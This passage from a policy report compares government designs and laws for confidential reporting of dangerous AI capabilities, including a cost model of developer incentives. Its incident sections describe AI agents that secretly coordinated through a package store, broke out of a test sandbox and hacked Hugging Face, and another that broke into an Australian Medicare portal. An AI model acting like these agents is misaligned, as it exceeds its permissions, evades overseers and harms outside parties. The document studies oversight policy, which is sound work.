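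Kolt and colleagues would also have developers disclose a model's architecture, data and training methods to the government alone. O'Brien and colleagues would leave these details out of reports. Kolt and colleagues argue that officials can't assess a technology they don't understand, and compare these officials to aviation regulators, who are allowed to inspect new aircraft thoroughly. The argument for leaving the details out is that a government file containing them would attract thieves and make companies reluctant to report. The shorter report seems better for a first warning, since someone protecting a substation doesn't need to know how the developer trained the model. But officials who want to predict when other companies will reach the same capability need to know whether it came from more computing power or a new method.

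To make developers less reluctant to report, Kolt and colleagues suggest removing a company's name from the copies of its reports that go to competitors and outside experts, and protecting it from some legal liability for what it reports. Developers might also pay a deposit and get it back gradually if they take part in good faith. A harder problem is that a company that must report its test results has a reason to test less. Kolt and colleagues leave open whether a developer should report at a fixed time before release or when a model crosses a threshold.

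Wasil and colleagues propose relying less on the company's own report. Officials would interview researchers at the top three to five developers regularly, perhaps monthly, and ask which capabilities worried them most. Inspectors would work inside the companies, as they do at nuclear power plants, and people who can recognise an AI emergency would staff a hotline. These measures might catch a capability that someone noticed outside a formal test, which the federal rule in force in 2024 didn't require developers to report.

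A new emergency office would write plans, run drills and alert the President. In one scenario, an AI system begins to speed up AI research so much that its developer may lose control of it. Within 48 hours of detecting this, the government halts further development, secures the system's weights and brings experts together. The scenario gives no legal basis for the halt.

Anthropic made a much narrower request in its 6 March submission to the White House on the government's planned AI strategy (Anthropic, 2025). It recommended creating classified and unclassified channels for AI companies and intelligence agencies to share intelligence about threats, according to *Anthropic's submission to the White House's RFI on AI policy*, a forum post with the text. It also asked for faster security clearances for people in the industry. These requests came under the heading of protecting the companies'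 own security, so they were probably more about spies and hackers than about what models can do. A developer could use the same channels to report a dangerous capability, but the request wouldn't require it to.

Only one of these designs includes a veto. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) imagines, without arguing for or against it, that the US government has taken over AGI development and runs it as a single project. The project's technical teams would report at regular intervals, each time they increased computing power by a set amount, and whenever a model showed a capability on a fixed list. The reports would go to a board of technical experts, chosen officials in the executive branch, and two internal teams that audit the project and estimate its risks. The threshold for reporting a capability would be lower than the threshold for stopping work,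 so the board would usually hear of a danger before it had to make a decision.

For emergencies, Hastings-Woodhouse suggests a channel modeled on CRITIC, a system that has carried urgent national security warnings to the President and other top officials since 1959. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time critical intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than an hour.

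Congress would give the board legal power over the project. The teams would need a supermajority of the board's votes before training a large model, using it internally or giving it access to new systems. Any member of the technical staff could also halt training briefly, but longer pauses would need more senior approval. The board's veto would be easier to enforce than one over a private company, because the government would already run the project. However, the board would face pressure from officials who wanted the project to succeed, which is close to what Kokotajlo fears.

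| Design | Recipients | Trigger | Content | Secrecy | Power to respond |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | Coordinator, then lead agencies and their working groups | Evidence of a dangerous capability | Test results, safeguards, computing power; no training methods | No release under public-records law; limited sharing | Agencies' existing powers; no veto |
| Kolt and colleagues | Government, participating developers, independent experts | Left open | Risks and safeguards; training details for government only | Secure delivery; some copies without company names | Further tests and new rules; no veto |
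| Wasil and colleagues | Emergency office, then the President | Interviews, inspections, tips and company reports | What employees and inspectors have seen, plus test results | Privileged access for inspectors | Emergency halt, on an unstated legal basis |
| Anthropic | Intelligence agencies | Continuing exchange | Intelligence about threats | Classified and unclassified channels | Agencies' existing powers |
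| Hastings-Woodhouse | Board, chosen officials, audit and risk teams; the President in emergencies | Regular dates, growth in computing power, listed capabilities | Test results and arguments that the model is safe | Secure government network for urgent messages | Veto by the board; staff and the President can halt training |

None of the five designs names the Gang of Eight or a similar group of congressional leaders as the recipient. Hastings-Woodhouse's design comes closest to using a very small group, but her board consists of technical experts who can consult the project's staff and refuse permission. Under Wasil and colleagues' proposal, the emergency office would advise Congress on general preparedness, but urgent warnings would go to the President. Congress's main role in these designs is to pass the laws that create the offices and give them power.

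### What has become of the designs

O'Brien and colleagues and Kolt and colleagues both wrote while an executive order from President Biden required developers of the largest models to give the government their safety test results. The order relied on a power that the government had mostly used to survey the defence industry. O'Brien and colleagues doubted that this power could support a permanent reporting system, and they wanted Congress to pass a stronger law. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that the federal requirement ended when the order was reversed in January 2025. In late 2026 Congress was still hearing calls for a new one, although some state and European laws now require reporting.

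The closest arrangement to the O'Brien design in 2026 was its fallback, voluntary reporting, but without the design's central office. Anthropic decided which agencies to brief about Mythos Preview, and CISA got access later than some others. A coordinator that sent each report to the agency in charge of that risk might well have prevented the delay.

Parts of Kolt and colleagues' scheme resemble the Frontier Model Forum's guidelines on biological risk, which also recommend giving different readers different amounts of detail. But developers face no penalty for ignoring those guidelines.

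Wasil and colleagues wanted agencies to know their responsibilities before an emergency. CISA evidently didn't when it finally got full access to Mythos Preview.

In *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan*, Anthropic welcomed much of the administration's AI strategy. It said that many of the plan's recommendations reflected its own submission, and that the plan strengthened safety testing and "security coordination". AI companies and the government worked together privately in 2026, as in the April briefings and the joint test of Mythos Preview, but neither shows that a permanent channel of the kind Anthropic requested exists.

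The centralised project remains hypothetical, since private companies still build the frontier models. They can train a model or use it internally without approval from a board like the one Hastings-Woodhouse describes.

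## What the law makes developers report in confidence

In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI chose to brief officials about their models. The law requires developers to make some reports, but a test showing that a model can do something dangerous often doesn't trigger that duty alone. The duty may begin only when someone is hurt, when the developer assesses the risk of using the model in-house, or when the model goes on sale. A federal rule that has since lapsed came closest to covering the test result itself.

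### The federal duty of 2023

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, directed the Commerce Department to collect reports from companies developing or intending to develop a "dual-use foundation model", roughly a large general-purpose model that could seriously threaten security or public health. Until the department set a technical definition, the order covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA.

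These companies had to describe their training plans, how they protected their model weights, and the results of their red-team tests, in which testers try to get a model to do harm. At first, those results had to include any tests of whether the model made biological weapons easier to obtain, could find and exploit software flaws, or could copy itself. A company that ran no such tests had no results to report. The reporting duty applied even if the company never planned to release the model.

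The order required reports "on an ongoing basis" and left the timetable to the Commerce Department. In September 2024 the department proposed that companies report every quarter and answer its follow-up questions within 30 days.

The legal basis was the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the President demand information from industry, by subpoena if necessary. Wilful refusal could bring a fine of up to $10,000 or a year in prison, and an official who wilfully disclosed information a company had asked to keep confidential faced the same penalty. Prosecutors could also use the general law against false statements to the government to charge a company that lied. Commerce could therefore demand more than a company had volunteered, but the order gave it no power to stop the company from training or releasing a model.

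President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before Commerce had finalized its proposed rule. Congress had never passed the reporting duty into law, so revoking the order ended it. The voluntary federal review under Executive Order 14409 doesn't replace that duty.

### California's summaries of internal risk

The main American reporting duty now in force comes from a state law, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Those developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which the law calls large frontier developers, have extra duties.

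Under one of these duties, a large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its own internal use of its models. Summaries are due every three months, or on "another reasonable schedule" that the developer chooses and gives the office in writing. The office, which normally coordinates the state's response to fires and earthquakes, runs an online portal for these reports, which it describes on its *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page.

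The office must restrict the summaries, which are exempt from California's public-records law, to staff with a specific need to know. SB 53 lets the office and the state's Attorney General share incident reports and employees' warnings with the governor, the legislature, the federal government or other state agencies, but this permission doesn't cover the summaries of internal risk. The office could perhaps share them under some other power, but SB 53 gives it no clear way to tell CISA about a dangerous model.

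The developer also has to report only its assessment of a risk, not the capability that creates it. Suppose a model can design a dangerous virus, but only twenty trusted employees can use it. The developer might reasonably conclude that internal use is very unlikely to cause a catastrophe, and its summary could be reassuring without describing what the model can do. The law sets no minimum content for a summary and doesn't require the developer to attach test results.

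SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must do this in one of three ways:

- by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- by carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
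- by escaping the control of its developer or user

A model that makes a human hacker far more effective, while the human stays in charge, doesn't clearly fit any of these.

Quarterly reporting is also slow. Anthropic used Mythos Preview internally for six weeks before announcing it, so a quarterly summary could have reached the state after the announcement.

Incidents have shorter deadlines. Any frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to the office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model counts as an incident only if it leads to death or injury. The definition also includes harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about. Finally, it covers a model that deceives its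 developer to get around monitoring, if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows that the risk of catastrophe has materially increased. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, nobody was reported injured, so the escape would probably count only if the models had deceived OpenAI in this way.

A large developer that fails to report, or makes a materially false statement about catastrophic risk, faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty. A developer has a defence if its statement was made in good faith and was reasonable at the time. A million dollars is not much to a company with billions in revenue, although a lawsuit would also bring bad publicity.

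SB 53 requires the Office of Emergency Services to review the incident reports that developers send and, from 2027, to publish an anonymised annual summary of them. It doesn't require a similar public summary of the reports on internal risk. The office can't halt anything under the law.

### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act is similar to California's law but has a shorter deadline. Developers will have to report a safety incident within 72 hours of determining that it occurred. The duties take effect on 1 January 2027. The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for a first violation, such as failing to report or making false statements, and up to $3 million for later ones.

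The act creates an oversight office within the state's Department of Financial Services, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026). The department is a promising choice because it supervises banks and insurers and already requires them to report serious cyber incidents within 72 hours. Its staff know how to handle urgent reports from reluctant companies, though they will have to learn about AI.

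The version New York's legislature passed in June 2025 also prohibited developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The legislature and Governor Kathy Hochul later agreed on amendments that removed this ban. The new office will be able to assess developers and publish annual reports, but not to block a release.

With SB 315, Illinois became the first state to require annual independent audits of whether developers comply with the law's frontier AI safeguards, according to Broadband Breakfast. The audits start in 2028. Auditors can check whether a company's staff followed its written procedures, which officials can't do by reading a summary. But an annual audit is too slow to serve as a warning about a new capability.

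Anthropic and OpenAI took part in the negotiations over the Illinois law and also helped shape New York's. This may explain why the laws require documents that these companies mostly produce already. The laws are still useful because they require a company to keep reporting even if it would prefer to stop.

### The European Union's model reports

The EU's AI Act has stricter rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning models capable enough to cause serious harm across the EU. The act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of the American threshold. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will. Officials learn from the notice that a large model exists or is coming, but not what it can do.

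The developer must also evaluate the model, reduce its systemic risks, and report serious incidents without undue delay to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. A Code of Practice published in July 2025 describes how to meet these duties. Signing is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, while Meta refused. A developer that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it complies with the act.

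Under the code, a developer sends the AI Office a model report by the time it places the model on the market. The report describes the model, the risks the developer looked for, how it tested for them, and the results. It also explains why the developer considers the remaining risk acceptable. The developer can't redact the AI Office's copy unless national security law requires it to. A developer that needs more time and is acting in good faith can send an interim report first and the full one up to 15 business days later. The developer must update the report when it has reason to think its argument for safety no longer holds.

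The code also gives developers two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm to health, property or the environment.

The act requires officials to protect trade secrets and other confidential information in these reports, though they can share what national authorities need for enforcement. The developer may publish a summarised version.

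The AI Office has much stronger powers than its American counterparts. It can demand further documents, test the model itself or appoint independent experts to test it. The Commission can then require the developer to reduce a risk, restrict sales of the model in the EU, or withdraw it from the market. Since August 2026 the Commission has also been able to fine developers for breaking the rules, giving misleading information or refusing access. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of the developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

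Recipients of confidential reports differ in what they can do with them. California's emergency office can keep reports on file, pass on certain kinds and publish statistics, but SB 53 gives it no power to demand the evidence behind a summary it finds suspiciously vague. The Commerce Department could ask for more information under the 2023 order but could not stop a release. The European Commission can ask for more information, fine the developer and take the model off the EU market. A developer has more reason to report fully to an official who can obtain whatever it leaves out.

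### The same finding under California and EU law

The invented model from the earlier example could seize control of the protective relays in a simulated electrical substation. Suppose a large developer in California uses this model only inside the company, to write code. On 1 February 2027, its testers confirm that the model can attack the relays without human help. Nobody has been hurt, and the model hasn't tried to deceive anyone.

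Under California law, the finding isn't a critical safety incident, so the 15-day deadline doesn't apply. The developer must publish and follow a safety framework that explains how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk from internal use, so its staff probably assess whether the model could attack a real substation from inside the company's network. If the next summary is due on 31 March, the Office of Emergency Services learns of the assessment 58 days after the finding.

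The summary might state that the model has strong hacking skills, that the company monitors it closely, and that the risk of a catastrophe is low. If this is accurate, the developer has complied. Under SB 53, the office can't demand the test results or order the company to stop using the model, and it has no clear authority to alert CISA or the companies that make the relays.

The EU might receive no report about a model that a company uses only internally. The AI Act's duties generally apply only if a developer places a model on the EU market. According to an explanatory passage in the act, they don't apply to a model used for purely internal processes that aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. A company could argue that its internal coding assistant is therefore exempt. A regulator could reply that a model that writes most of the code for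 a public chatbot is essential to that chatbot. The regulator would have a weaker case if employees used the model only for research.

If the company releases the model in the EU on 1 September, the AI Office should have a model report that includes the relay tests by that day, 212 days after the finding. The Office can run its own tests, and if the safeguards are poor, the Commission can require better ones or restrict sales. The Commission can also take a model off the market, but that power is of little use against a model the company never releases.

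In this example California can do very little with what it is told, and the EU, which can do a great deal, is told months later or never. For an unreleased model like Anthropic's "Model 2", the California summary could be the only one of these reports that any official receives.

### The FRONTIER Act

A bill in Congress would give one federal department both the early report and the power to act on it. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican from California, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026, in the week that OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face became public. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026) quotes Erin Houchin, a Republican cosponsor, describing a model's escape from its developer's test environment as an incident that "shouldn't stay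 behind closed doors". But the bill relies partly on reports that the public wouldn't see.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would give frontier developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. Theft of model weights or loss of control would count even if nobody were hurt, so the bill would probably cover the Hugging Face break-in. Its definition of catastrophic risk also includes help with a cyber weapon that isn't publicly available, which would fill the gap in California's law around human hackers who use AI.

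Large developers would also have to report catastrophic risk from their models, including from internal use. A developer is "large" if it has revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years. The Under Secretary would have 180 days after enactment to set up a confidential way to report incidents, according to PolicyRisk, a bill-summary site. Outside assessors' reports to the Under Secretary would be exempt from the Freedom of Information Act. State attorneys general could also opt in to receive reports, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), so more officials would see them than under SB 53.

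A developer that fails to report could owe up to $1 million per violation per day, or $90 million for one violation lasting 90 days. In California, it would owe at most $1 million if a court counted the whole failure to report as a single violation.

The bill's strongest provision would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order would expire after 45 days. A final order would require a written finding and last 90 days, and renewing it would require a new finding. The developer could seek an expedited hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then challenge it in court. Violating an order could cost up to $10 million per violation per day, and a wilful violation would be a crime.

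| Law or bill | Who receives reports | Main reports and timing | Highest penalty for not reporting | Power to halt a model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (ended January 2025) | Commerce Department | Training plans, security and red-team results; quarterly under the proposed rule | $10,000 or a year in prison | None |
| SB 53 | California's Office of Emergency Services | Summaries of internal risk, usually quarterly; incidents within 15 days | $1 million per violation | None |
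| RAISE Act (duties from January 2027) | Office in New York's Department of Financial Services | Incidents within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million | None |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | AI Office | Model report by release; incidents within 2 to 15 days | 3 per cent of turnover or €15 million | Can restrict or withdraw a model on the EU market |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Under Secretary of Commerce | Incidents within 72 hours; risks from models, including internal use | $1 million per violation per day | Secretary can suspend even internal use |

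How soon the Secretary could act depends on what "imminent" means. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk requires only a foreseeable risk of great harm. On a broad reading, the Secretary could therefore issue an order as soon as the danger exists, even if no attack is near, though a court might well require more. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes independent verification of AI, praised the bill but wanted the government to be able to make companies fix weak safeguards before a catastrophe is imminent.

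The bill also gives outside verifiers a way to trigger an order. The largest developers would have to hire a licensed verifier who could see unredacted records at any time. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary. The government would depend more on smaller frontier developers' own reports.

### The missing protection for employees

Employees are an important check on a developer's reports, since they may know what the company left out. The FRONTIER Act grew out of a broader draft that Obernolte and Trahan released in June. The contents page of that draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), lists whistleblower protections alongside transparency and independent verification. The July bill has no whistleblower section. Critics object that it would create a confidential channel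 for warnings but give employees who used the channel no federal protection against being fired.

This is a serious weakness because, as METR found, companies can answer questions carefully without being frank. An employee can tell a regulator what else to ask for.

California already protects some of these employees. SB 53 covers staff responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer can't punish them for telling the Attorney General or a federal authority about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, if they have reasonable cause to believe it exists. Larger developers must also let these employees report anonymously inside the company. The FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing new duties on developers in transparency, auditing and incident reporting, and Trahan's office names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as targets of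 this clause. It isn't clear whether California's whistleblower rules would survive, since they deal with employment as well as transparency. If they didn't, the federal bill could leave Californian employees with less protection than they have now.

### The bill's fate by December 2026

Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a vote in December. The politics changed when Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the November elections. On the 19th, Trahan outlined a new version that would let stronger state laws stand and allow federal officials to order developers to correct inadequate safeguards, which is close to what Fathom had asked for. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, cite a Politico report that she might go ahead without Obernolte, who hadn't agreed to the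 changes.

Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported that Trahan had not released the full text of her bill by the end of November. The country still had no comprehensive federal AI law on 2 December, when Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026) described the continuing dispute over state powers. Any bill that hasn't passed when the new Congress convenes on 3 January 2027 lapses, so Trahan would have to reintroduce hers.

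*Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) cited sources in September who said that only a Senate bill by Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune had a chance of passing before 2027. A narrower House proposal, the AI Incident Reporting Act, would let officials share reports with intelligence agencies and law enforcement where appropriate, according to the Office of Rep. Moran. Developers would send a first report and add details later. Like other reporting duties limited to incidents, this one would not cover the relay finding.

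## When a confidential report changes what a developer does

Even if overseers can suspend a model, as the Secretary of Commerce could under the FRONTIER Act, a report changes what the developer does only if several conditions hold:

1. The developer notices the danger.
2. It reports the danger truthfully, and early enough for a response to matter.
3. The overseers understand the report.
4. They have the power to act.
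5. They choose to use it.

The report also has to change what the developer does. Anthropic said it withheld Mythos Preview because of the model's hacking ability, so it might well have done so without briefing any officials.

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) lists ways that governments could lose the ability to restrain AI. One is that somebody finishes training a model that can cause a catastrophe or help build another model that can. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 specialised chips, which inspectors have a fair chance of finding, but running it afterwards takes only a few. A government also couldn't easily prove to a rival that every copy was gone. Barnett concludes that governments should prevent the training of such models, which is far more than most reporting schemes attempt. His argument matters less for a danger that defenders can patch. For the worst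 dangers, though, overseers who hear only about finished models hear too late to prevent the training, which would have been the easiest way to act.

### A simple model with invented numbers

The following model is only an illustration, and its numbers don't describe any real company. Suppose a developer knows that one of its AI systems is dangerous. It has three options:

- **Hold the system back.** This costs the developer M in lost sales and lost ground to rivals.
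- **Report the danger and carry on.** The overseers understand the report with probability u. If they understand it, they act with probability a, which costs the developer L. The expected cost is u × a × L.
- **Conceal the danger and carry on.** Somebody finds out with probability d, which costs the developer F in fines, lawsuits and lost trust. The expected cost is d × F.

A developer that only wants to minimize its losses will hold back after reporting if u × a × L exceeds M. Otherwise, it will carry on and risk a response from the overseers. Its loss from reporting is therefore the smaller of M and u × a × L, and it will report only if d × F exceeds that amount.

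Suppose M is $100 million, L is $400 million, F is $500 million and d is 0.1. Concealment then has an expected cost of $50 million. If the overseers are weak, with u at 0.3 and a at 0.2, reporting to them and then ignoring them has an expected cost of only $24 million. The developer reports because this is less than the expected cost of concealment, and ignores the overseers because it is less than M.

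With strong overseers, where u is 0.9 and a is 0.8, a developer that reported and went ahead would face an expected cost of 288, so it would hold back instead, at a cost of 100. But concealment still costs only 50, so the developer doesn't report. If d rises to 0.4, concealment costs 200, and the developer reports and holds back.

| Overseers | d | u × a × L | d × F | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
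| Weak (u = 0.3, a = 0.2) | 0.1 | 24 | 50 | Reports and carries on |
| Middling (u = 0.5, a = 0.4) | 0.1 | 80 | 50 | Conceals |
| Strong (u = 0.9, a = 0.8) | 0.1 | 288 | 50 | Conceals |
| Weak (u = 0.3, a = 0.2) | 0.4 | 24 | 200 | Reports and carries on |
| Strong (u = 0.9, a = 0.8) | 0.4 | 288 | 200 | Reports and holds back |

The developer reports and holds back only if u × a × L and d × F both exceed M. With these numbers, u × a has to be above 0.25 and d above 0.2. Better detection therefore doesn't make up for weak overseers, or vice versa.

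Overseers with moderate power do worst. They are threatening enough to deter the developer from reporting, but the developer wouldn't have held back even if it had reported to them. A government that gives its officials a little more power, without a better way to find out what companies hide, could therefore lose the reports it used to get and gain nothing.

This also means that a steady flow of voluntary reports is poor evidence that a channel restrains anyone. The April 2026 briefings to committee staff, who couldn't stop anything, fit the first row of the table, but they are equally consistent with the two companies sincerely wanting help with defence.

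Governments can also try to lower M. They could adopt a rule that restrains rivals at the same time, or let the developer sell to vetted customers in the meantime. If holding back cost only 40, the developer would report to strong overseers and hold back even with d at 0.1. Competition raises M. If a close rival raised it to 300, the developer would conceal the danger again even with d at 0.4, because concealment would cost 200 and reporting 288.

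### What the model leaves out

The people who run AI companies may hold a dangerous model back because they don't want anyone to get hurt. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview even though its policy didn't require it to. In August 2026 OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model because it couldn't rule out that Astra had reached the "critical" threshold in its safety framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). As far as anyone has reported, no official ordered the delay.

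It is hard to tell whether a developer holds back out of conscience or concern for its reputation. OpenAI gave the news about Astra to Axios first, so it may have wanted some credit for being careful. A company that gains customers or recruits by looking responsible loses less than M when it holds back. Concern for reputation can also discourage a company from reporting if it expects the report to leak.

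A developer may also have a selfish reason to stop, regardless of what the overseers think, because its model might damage its own servers. During the July 2026 tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI's models also attacked OpenAI's own systems.

The model's most worrying omission is officials who prefer speed. It assumes that overseers who understand a danger will want less of it. But the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports the Trump administration, argues in *Under the Radar* (2026) that hacking abilities like those of Anthropic's Mythos 5 are already "must-haves" for American national security agencies. The same paper calls for more reporting. An official who agrees might respond to a report by asking for access to the AI and urging the company on. L would then be a gain to the developer instead of a loss, so the developer would report gladly and slow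 nothing down.

### The Hugging Face break-in

The model also assumes that the developer knows about the danger. OpenAI didn't know that its models had broken into Hugging Face until after Hugging Face announced the break-in.

The models were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. They were running as agents, working through long tasks by themselves with software tools. They weren't supposed to have internet access, but they could fetch software packages from an internal store. A technical report that OpenAI released in August 2026 describes what happened in that store over the preceding months.

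On 12 May an agent in a training run left a note in the store asking for a missing file. Other agents found notes like this and added their own, until they had a working message board. By 26 May agents had exploited a flaw in the store to reach the internet. Around then, an internal team saw the message board and some of the forbidden internet access.

A security tool raised an alarm on 27 June. The responders traced it to ExploitGym and saw that the agents were using the store as a message board, but the on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop. A week later the agents' activity crashed the store, and OpenAI found that somebody had gained administrator control of it. The company rebuilt the store and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July. The next day agents reached the internet again. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face's production systems, apparently looking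 for material that would help them pass the test.

Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. It had already reported the break-in to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether its own data was safe. On 19 July OpenAI's monitoring flagged suspicious activity in its research systems, which at first seemed unrelated. On 20 July investigators found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after the attack. OpenAI told the public on 21 July.

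Michael Dalton, an OpenAI security engineer, gave a simpler account at a conference in August. He said staff hadn't realised that OpenAI's models had broken out a second time until Hugging Face's disclosure, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *They said they would build AI safely. Then it went rogue*. The written report attributes the discovery more to OpenAI's own alarm. In both accounts, Hugging Face knew about the break-in before OpenAI did.

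Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that the company had "missed and failed to act on several warning signs". For a reporting law, the failures to act are more troubling than the missed signs. Some employees had seen the message board by late May, but the leaders responsible for incident response still hadn't recognized its significance in early July. A deadline that starts when "the developer" discovers something depends heavily on which employee's knowledge counts. If the on-call staff had been required to tell an official about the June alarm, the official might at least have asked why the test was still running.

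A reporting duty tied to release would not have covered the danger, because the model that caused most of the damage was a research prototype that only a few staff used and that OpenAI never meant to sell.

OpenAI has since expanded its automated monitoring of the reasoning that models write out as they work. It says this system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. OpenAI made that estimate with hindsight, but it is plausible given how openly the agents discussed their plans. If responders can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI now expects them to pause the activity. The outline of its new response plan includes telling affected parties "where appropriate" and doesn't mention telling governments.

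### The Medicare portal

OpenAI searched for similar incidents and found an earlier one in Australia. This time the company knew about the break-in for about a month before it told anyone in the government.

Early on 19 June, Australian time (18 June in the United States), an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending. It failed to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, then broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the national health insurance system, and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI said its review found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records.

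Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next from almost 100 pages of emails and texts that the government released to parliament. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, 54 days after the break-in. It emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, 29 days later, on 10 September. The email went to an inbox for security tips from the public, where staff found it in a daily check almost 36 hours later. The Prime Minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard of the incident nine days after the email was sent and three months after the break-in.

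The email seems to have been accurate. It explained how the model had made the server carry out its instructions, and OpenAI offered a briefing and supporting evidence. But the company described the incident as a "security vulnerability" and sent the email to people whose job is to fix vulnerabilities. They spent several days confirming the flaw, as they should have. Different people needed to hear the more important news, that an American company's AI agent had broken into a government system without anyone telling it to.

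More senior contacts were available. Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, met Sam Altman in September, about a week before the government was formally informed of the incident, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. OpenAI's security team had already recorded it, though Altman may not have known.

OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October. He said the company had waited because it "wanted to understand more of the facts" (Information Age, *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*). Asked why nobody had called a minister, he said staff had seen it as a technical matter and wanted to contact their technical counterparts (KBC, *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks 'not good enough'*). The lesson he drew was that "it is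 better to inform, even with partial information" (The Straits Times, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*, 2026).

His explanation is believable, and it is a problem for any channel that relies on the developer's judgment. Engineers reasonably want to confirm a finding before they alarm a government, and confirming it can take a month even if nobody is hiding anything. A short deadline for a first report, with details to follow, would deal with such delays better than a large fine for lying.

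The case is also some evidence against the model's cynical developer. Kwon agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email, so OpenAI reported it even though the chance of outside detection was low. Conscience may explain this, but the company was also under intense scrutiny after Hugging Face and was notifying more than 100 organisations around the world. With so many employees and outsiders involved, it may have expected the truth to come out.

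OpenAI said it now monitors models in training in real time and notifies the people affected even before it fully understands an incident. It told the government of New South Wales about another break-in within 48 hours. That is a large improvement on 83 days, although Australian politicians were watching the company closely at the time.

Anthropic told the same hearing that it had reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no similar case involving Australian government websites. This may well be true, but the committee had no way to check it.

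### Written promises and staff warnings

Companies sometimes promise in advance what they will do about a dangerous model. They make these promises in safety frameworks, which set out their thresholds and safeguards. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's framework scored highest, at 34 per cent, and Cohere's lowest, at 8 per cent. The median was 18 per cent.

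The wording matters most for confidential reporting. Most of the companies used phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps such as pausing development, and often left unclear who would make the final decision. An overseer who learns that a model has crossed a threshold can't hold the company to a promise that it "may consider" a pause. In the model, vague promises reduce both d and F because outsiders struggle to show that the company broke its word. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework, but Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation is legally unclear.

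The low scores need some caution because Stelling and colleagues scored documents, not conduct, and a company could behave better or worse than its framework suggests. They also think low scores may be natural in such a young field. But a company that adopted its peers' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent, which suggests that firmer promises were possible. Some of the documents have changed since. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting its framework, most of which dated from 2023.

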